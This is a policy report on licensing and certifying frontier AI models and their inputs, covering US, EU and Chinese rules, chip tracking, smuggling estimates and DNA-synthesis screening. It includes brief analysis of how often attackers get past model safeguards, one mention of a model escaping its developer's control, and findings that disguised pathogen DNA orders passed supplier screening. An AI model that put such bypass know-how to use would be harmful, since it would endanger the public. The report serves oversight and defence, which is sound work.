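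Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already gone to court for the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the group and the administration reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records included the seven-page framework and 28 messages naming trusted partners. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

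It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, but the rules can still be public. Aircraft makers know every requirement before certification tests begin, and a maker that fails can find out which requirement it missed.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a company's model while a favoured rival releases its own. It does not claim either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was already fighting the Department of Defense in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", so the June order was likely to raise suspicion whatever the reason for it.

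Five Democratic senators warned in a letter that customers might move to Chinese models if access to American ones became unpredictable (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Many Chinese models have published weights, so an opaque restriction on closed American products could push customers toward models that no government can control much after release.

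A developer has few remedies under the executive order, which says it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps power for Congress to overrule the president.

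### What Congress has proposed

A general licensing scheme would probably need a new law, because American courts increasingly expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. A scheme might also face a free-speech challenge, particularly if it restricted the publication of software. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and carry the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, but a licensing law with similar protections would be easier to defend.

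In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an early proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

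The bill requires developers to participate, but it does not appear to require a good result. A developer could still release a model after receiving a worrying report, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The minimum penalty is also small for the largest companies. It is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent each day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft that relies more on disclosure, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before each new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.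 The draft would also override some state laws, which Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called a "non-starter".

The two representatives turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act in July. The Act adds emergency orders, which officials could issue during an "imminent catastrophic risk". A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk of catastrophe. The power suits a model that has escaped its developer's control better than one that slowly makes weapons knowledge easier to get. An official might struggle to show that easier access to weapons knowledge posed an impending risk until someone had nearly finished a weapon.

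Under the Act, licensed assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, and two competent assessors could easily disagree. The reporting rule is stronger because it counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody has yet used them to cause harm, which Illinois's law does not do.

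In September, Senate negotiators came closest to proposing a real power to refuse a release. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters account, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also give developers a duty of care, a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how strong the government's power would be or who would run the tests.

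The three negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

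None of these proposals had become law a month after the election. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Until Congress acts, the strongest American power to stop a release remains the export-control letter, and no court has yet decided whether the June letter was lawful.

### What the EU can order

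The EU passed its law first, but the AI Act did not create a licence for frontier models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act gives very different duties to the makers of models and the makers of AI systems, the finished products that use those models. Some high-risk systems, such as certain tools for screening job applicants, need a formal assessment before sale, but general-purpose models do not. Makers of high-risk systems can often carry out the assessment themselves.

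The developer of such a model must instead prepare technical documents, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is among the most advanced, the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not have to wait for the European Commission to approve the results.

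On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are inadequate, evaluate the model itself. To do this, it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer that refuses.

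According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which would be hard to treat as a routine expense. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the €15 million limit is more than a year's revenue.

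This is a considerable power, and it also covers American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU. But if the Commission is short of staff or learns about a danger late, the model stays on sale, whereas under a licensing scheme the same delay would keep it off the market. The EU approach therefore avoids holding up safe products but allows some dangerous ones to be sold for a time.

That drawback may be acceptable for a closed model, which the developer can switch off when the Commission orders it, but no order can recall published weights. The most valuable change would be a short waiting period before anyone published the weights of an advanced model, so that the Commission could use its existing powers in time.

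Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because many frontier models are newer, this grace period matters less for future dangers than for older models that people have already downloaded.

### China's assessment and filing system

China comes closest to requiring permission before launch. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

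The provider assesses its service, alone or with an outside assessor, and gives the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can test the service and ask for changes before the national regulator completes the filing. A provider that launches without a filing risks an order to suspend its service. A product that only calls a model already on file usually goes through a lighter local registration.

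The regulator had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has added more since. These figures suggest that a government can review hundreds of AI services, but they do not show how thorough each review was or how many applicants gave up.

The pass marks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, a February 2024 technical document by China's national cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The assessor draws the following samples.

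| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

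The last test, which fails models that refuse too much, is a good idea that Western proposals could copy.

The other pass marks are far too low for a scheme against proliferation. A model can pass while giving unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 test questions and answering 15 (5%) of the 300 questions it should refuse. If each attempt to get past the safeguards had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. A failure rate that may be tolerable for insults is too high for instructions that help someone make a pathogen.

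The 2024 document lists 31 risks that the test questions must cover. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism and false information, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct (such as stealing trade secrets), violations of people's rights (such as privacy) and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The test bank must contain at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others.

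The list includes terrorism and harm to national security, so its purpose is not only political censorship. The document also calls for providers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no separate pass mark for these dangers, so a model could do well on all 31 risks and still be excellent at breaking into a company's network.

The measures leave a larger gap for published weights, because they regulate services for the public in China, while anyone in the world can download the weights. China's system evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite the model's hacking ability, and the system's main tests would have given officials little reason to block it.

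China's system still includes a routine procedure that can hold up a launch, which the United States and the European Union lack. If Chinese leaders decided that dangerous capabilities mattered as much as political content, officials could add tests for hacking and biology and extend the procedure to published weights. They would not have to persuade companies to accept the principle of review. The procedure is also a warning to other countries, because a government that can refuse a model for helping with weapons can use a similar process to refuse a model for the opinions in its output.

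### Liability and disclosure instead of a gate

Critics of licensing would let developers release models without permission and make them pay for harm afterwards. One bill that takes this approach, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue companies whose systems harmed them, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A draft called the Trump America AI Act would similarly give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

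The argument for liability is that a court can examine a failure after it happens, whereas an assessor has to predict how a model will fail. Developers know their models better than any official, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Liability also lets developers release safe models without waiting for certification, and it can cover a dangerous model from a company too small to need a certificate.

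Disclosure supports this system. If developers publish their test results and report accidents, customers can avoid careless firms, researchers can spot mistakes, and injured people have evidence to use in court. Governments also learn which precautions work before making any compulsory. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a related worry that burdensome licensing would take away developers' freedom to experiment. They would regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models.

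The June episode strengthens this case. Officials used their power to block releases against a model with hundreds of millions of users and never published their evidence, whereas a lawsuit would have required somebody to show harm in public.

For proliferation, however, liability has a serious weakness, because the largest harms would exceed what most companies can pay. A developer worth $2 billion might have a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $2 million. A safeguard that halved the risk for $50 million a year would save the public $250 million but the company only $1 million, so a developer that thought only about money would not buy it.

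Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, since an insurer would charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI-assisted epidemic. Insurers would also cap their payouts.

Victims would also have to prove a connection between the model and the attack. For a closed model, the developer may have records of the attacker's requests. Anthropic kept customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, which helps to catch someone who attacks soon after asking for help but perhaps not someone who prepares for six months. When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, the developer has no records. Liability is therefore weakest against open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse. A foreign developer may also never appear in court.

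Requiring clearance before release has some of the same limits, since it cannot bind foreign developers with no presence in the market and assessors will miss some dangers. It also imposes a greater burden when the feared harm never occurs. These drawbacks are reasons to limit the requirement to a few models, but they do not justify exempting a model whose misuse could cause more deaths than any company could pay compensation for.

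Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, as the Senate negotiators' draft did with a duty of care and a power to block. They could rely on liability for most AI products, including those below any threshold, and require approval only where compensation cannot repair the damage. The clearest case is publishing model weights that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

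## Certifying chips, data centres and gene synthesis

Governments can set security conditions on the sale of advanced chips and synthetic DNA, whichever AI model the buyer builds or uses. A developer in another country can ignore an American or European certificate and publish its model's weights anyway, but it would struggle more without advanced chips, most of which are American designs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that in 2026 the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia. Similarly, an attacker who uses a model to plan a biological weapon may need to buy synthetic DNA.

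### Approved data centres

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, largely to keep them from China. A big data centre may buy tens of thousands of chips in many shipments. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end-user programme to data centres, so that it could approve an operator once instead of licensing each shipment. The programme already gave standing approval to trusted foreign buyers of other goods. To qualify, an operator had to describe its physical and computer security, its customers and its supply chain, and let American officials inspect the site. Once approved, it had to report to BIS regularly.

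The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have built a worldwide licensing system around such approvals. It let close allies buy chips freely but limited how many most other countries could buy. A company from an allied country could exceed those limits if it met strict security standards, kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in allied countries and put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. A company with a million identical chips could have put up to 70,000 of them in India.

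Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) reports. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

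By then the administration had made separate arrangements in the Gulf. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. Two months later, the Middle East Institute, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), urged the Commerce Department to publish those requirements. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell what the two companies had to prove or how an inspector would check it.

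In July 2026 BIS went further and let listed recipients in the UAE buy advanced chips without a licence. Covington says the list includes the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, the UAE government and eight American companies, among them Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and Core42 will lose this permission on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies. Other operators can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. That is little time to inspect a large data centre. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* says the UAE can reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year.

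Approving the buyer does not determine who will use the chips, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving anything across a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

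The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip speed. The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, and that an operator also needs a licence if it later changes how it uses the chips and passes the threshold. Operators that were already above it have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted qualifying American companies.

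All this depends on what the exporter and the operator know about their customers. A firm registered in Singapore may have an undisclosed Chinese parent, which counting the chips would not reveal. An inspector would have to read the operator's contracts and usage records as well as look at its racks.

Counting can still reveal that chips are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch says that possibly none of the missing processors reached China. A similar count could not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights.

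### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch also made the best current estimate of chip smuggling. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch approached the trade from both ends. It first added up indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never arrived and for smuggling that nobody had detected, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000. (The combined median is close to the higher figure because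 both estimates include a small chance of very large totals.)

The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess is that investigators discover about 25% of it, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases are also mostly unproven. In the largest, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but explicitly say only that $510 million of it reached China.

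Other evidence makes the estimate more credible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch's 169,000. Epoch partly borrowed CNAS's method, so trade records are more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

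On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

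In the written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and promised to keep investigating. Nvidia had developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to detect smuggling, but Huang had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The statement supports Epoch's view that smuggling happens, but it gives no figures to confirm the scale.

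### Finding a chip by signal delay

Several members of Congress want exported chips to carry a means of checking where they are. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A secure server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

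Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. Signals travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection might take 20 milliseconds to reply, which would not rule out Hong Kong. An honest operator therefore needs a good connection and a server fairly close by. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless another device holds a copy of its key, so the method's security depends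 on how well the hardware protects that key.

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the method to identify a chip's country but not its building. That would be enough to find many smuggled chips, or at least to detect that they had stopped responding. It would not help with rented computing power, because a chip in Malaysia sends the same response whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

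### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make this idea a condition of export. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or if there were signs of tampering.

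The draft does not require location tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says that the draft would also accept data-centre inspections or company statements. The strength of the scheme would therefore depend on which the Secretary chose, because a signed statement from an operator that has already sold its chips is worth very little.

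Rehman objects that the inspections are "periodic" when they should be random, since an operator who knows the date can prepare. The criticism is fair, because chips are small enough to move and an operator could borrow some for the day of the count. An inspector who compares serial numbers with the export records would catch borrowed chips, but the committee's text permits the government to keep such records without requiring it to.

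The timetable is also slow. The 2025 version gave the Secretary 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the later text doubled that. The committee also allowed two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them. If the law took effect in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones until about December 2030. The law would not affect chips already in China, including the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's estimate.

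In December 2026 the Act's supporters tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. The negotiated defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two others on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It was due before a House committee on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, but they were not yet law.

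### The chipmakers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in an interview relayed by Newsroom America that company representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

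The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also points out that the trade associations' position is circular, because they want the technology validated worldwide before the law requires it but oppose the law that would put it into use. Still, the technology is easier to get working on a prototype whose owner cooperates than on a stolen chip whose owner wants it to fail. Trials with hired attackers would give better evidence of feasibility than either side's assurances.

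Nvidia also objects on security grounds. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company called hardware features for tracking or disabling chips a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". A remote off switch does carry this danger, because someone who stole the means to operate it might shut down thousands of data centres at once. A location check needs no such switch, but it does add software that attackers could search for flaws, so an independent laboratory ought to examine it before it is built into every exported chip.

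Tracking requirements could also hurt chip sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible tracking in its H20 chips, and buyers elsewhere may also dislike equipment that reports to an American server. The chip lobby says the requirements would constrain a booming industry. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* describes a letter in which six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology argued the opposite. These companies have an interest in more tracking, but their argument has some merit, since a government that can check where chips are may be willing to approve larger sales. In a separate letter, the office of Senator Tom Cotton, a sponsor of the bill, concedes that "no tool is foolproof".

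### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence, written as a string of letters, and receives the molecule by post. Most buyers want the DNA for ordinary research or medicine, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins.

A careful supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. Because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, an expert then decides whether a match matters. The supplier also confirms who the customer is and where they work. If the sequence is worrying, the supplier asks what the DNA is for, and may refuse the order and alert the authorities. Members of an industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have promised to screen in this way. The consortium estimates that its members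 have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

The evidence on how well screening works is mixed. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 companies shipped them. The test shows that a company's promise to screen is weak evidence that its screening would stop a determined expert. It does not give the general failure rate, because skilled researchers ran it and it covered only one virus.

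Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, tested screening software alone. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, then ran the variants through four screening tools. The tools missed many, but after developers improved the software, it caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so the researchers had to predict which ones would be dangerous. The study is still a good model for a certification scheme, because the researchers told the developers about the weakness and gave them time to fix it before publishing.

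At the start of 2026, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union legally required every gene synthesis supplier to screen. An American framework of 2024 told institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance of October 2024 was voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

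A hypothetical example shows why the gap matters. Suppose 20 suppliers each refuse a dangerous order 95% of the time. If they warn one another about refused customers, so that nobody gets a second try, an attacker has a 5% chance of success. If they do not warn one another and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries all 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If a 21st supplier that does not screen is added, an attacker who picks a company at random has a 9.5% chance of success, so the scheme still stops most careless attackers. An attacker who knows about the 21st supplier succeeds every time, even if the other 20 improve their software from 95% to 99%.

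A country could forbid its residents to buy from foreign suppliers that don't screen orders, but customs officers cannot tell which sequence a tube of DNA contains. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that make DNA. Regulators could require manufacturers to build screening into these machines and check who buys them, which would be much easier than inspecting every laboratory.

### How inputs compare with models

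The three inputs differ in how well a certificate can control them.

| What the scheme certifies | Suppliers | Inspection | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Very few, with Nvidia far ahead | Countable, but easy to move | Smuggled, older or Chinese chips |
| Large data centres | Many operators, though five own most of the capacity | Buildings are easy to find, users are not | Smaller or undeclared sites |
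| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of companies | Suppliers can check every order, but a parcel reveals little | Unscreened suppliers and benchtop machines |
| Frontier models | A handful of closed developers and a growing number of open ones | Tests can miss abilities and ways round safeguards | Open-weight models, usually within months |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. A government could cover most of that computing power by certifying these companies' data centres. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, and the best time to add a security feature to a chip is during manufacture.

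Chips have another advantage, which is that smugglers can't copy them, whereas a thief who gets one copy of a model's weights can make any number of copies. An imperfect scheme for chips can therefore still achieve much of its purpose. If a location check had stopped half of the smuggling in Epoch's estimate, China would have had about 330,000 fewer H100-equivalents. DNA is more like model weights, because a laboratory can copy it. One successful order may be enough, so screening needs nearly complete coverage.

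However, chip scarcity protects only against people who need many chips. Training a frontier model or serving millions of users takes many thousands, but an attacker needs far fewer to run an open-weight model, and regulators would not notice a purchase that small under any plausible export rule. Chip controls can slow foreign developers who are beyond the reach of model certification, but they do little about a capability once the model's weights are public.

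A certificate for chips or a data centre also doesn't measure what a model trained with them can do, however well guarded the data centre is. Hospitals and arms laboratories use the same chips, so restricting them affects many harmless buyers. Chips could also help outsiders monitor how developers train AI. An order for DNA is much more directly linked to potential harm than a chip purchase is. The supplier can see the sequence, and most customers never order anything that needs an explanation.

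Certifying an input works better than certifying a model when a few suppliers control the input, someone can check it before delivery, and attackers cannot easily do without it. Chips meet these conditions well for training but poorly for small-scale misuse. DNA screening could meet them for many biological threats if governments made it compulsory and covered the remaining suppliers and machines. Screening would not stop an attacker who already had a dangerous organism or could find one in nature. But a supplier can refuse an order whether the customer got advice from a certified model, a stolen one or a file downloaded years earlier.

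## How certification would be run between countries

A national certificate is valid only in the country that requires it, but developers sell frontier models worldwide. Suppose a Canadian company wants to offer one model in Canada, Japan, Germany and Brazil, and each country requires its own certificate. Four authorities would then assess the same model, which would cost about $20 million at the earlier rough estimate of $5 million per model.

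Repeated assessment also makes theft more likely, because assessors need close access to the model and may need its weights. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 7.8% over four assessments and 18% over ten.

Governments could avoid duplicate certification by having an international body certify each country's oversight, by accepting one another's certificates, or by joining a central forum that sets rules for its members.

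### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for certifying countries. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify that a country's oversight of AI meets a minimum standard, which the paper calls jurisdictional certification. This certification would not cover AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

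In the example, Canada's regulator would assess the model, and the IAIO would assess Canada. The IAIO would check whether Canada had put the international standards into law and whether Canadian officials could enforce them. If the IAIO had certified all four countries, the other three could admit the model based on the Canadian regulator's assessment.

Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that a certified country might have to require:

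- a licence to develop and release any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, for which the company would describe the training and the hardware in advance
- a licence for companies that do such training, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- a licence for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed AI companies

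The 10²⁴ threshold is a tenth of the EU's, so it would now cover many models well behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it as training became more efficient.

Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. If Canada stopped enforcing its rules, the International AI Organization (IAIO) could withdraw Canada's certificate. A Canadian AI company would then lose its markets in all certified countries, even if its own model was safe. The severity of this penalty would give Canadian companies a strong reason to want a competent regulator, but it would also make the IAIO hesitate before punishing a whole country for one regulator's failure.

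Many international agreements are weak because punishing a country that breaks them takes political will. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each country to write the trade bans into its own law as a condition of certification. The bans would then apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But if a very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could collapse.

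The plan also limits how many people learn a developer's secrets. Canadian officials would inspect the Canadian company, so foreign inspectors would not need access to its weights or training methods. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country's own authorities would still impose any penalties.

Writing the standards might require some of those secrets, however. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the IAIO would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations to keep covering the same models. But the developer's government might not want to reveal the discovery. The government could recommend the lower threshold without explaining why, though other countries would then have less reason to agree. Regulators might also estimate the saving from models' test scores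 and training computation, without learning how the new method works.

The plan's weakest assumption is that countries will license AI. In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought that countries would probably adopt licensing, or something close to it, soon. By late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required a licence to release a frontier model. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a UN scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If the IAIO applied the three licences literally, it would have to refuse the United States a certificate and its members would have to ban American AI, so they would probably weaken the standard instead.

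A modest start might avoid this. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin with whatever minimum they agreed on and use their trade policies to attract others. Aviation, shipping and banking already have similar arrangements, and their records give some idea of what to expect.

### Audits of aviation and shipping authorities

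The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find it satisfactory. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. Anyone can look up a country's latest score in ICAO's *USOAP Results*.

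National authorities, rather than ICAO, ground aircraft, as Trager and colleagues explain. If the FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so a government that neglects safety risks losing access to the largest markets.

Between 1999 and 2024, ICAO audited nearly all of its members, 187 of 193. The six exceptions include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where war makes oversight and inspection difficult. The average score for the 159 countries in the ten-year comparison rose slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the worldwide average for 2025 at 69%.

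The details are less encouraging, because governments have found it easier to pass laws than to enforce them.

| What the auditors examined | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
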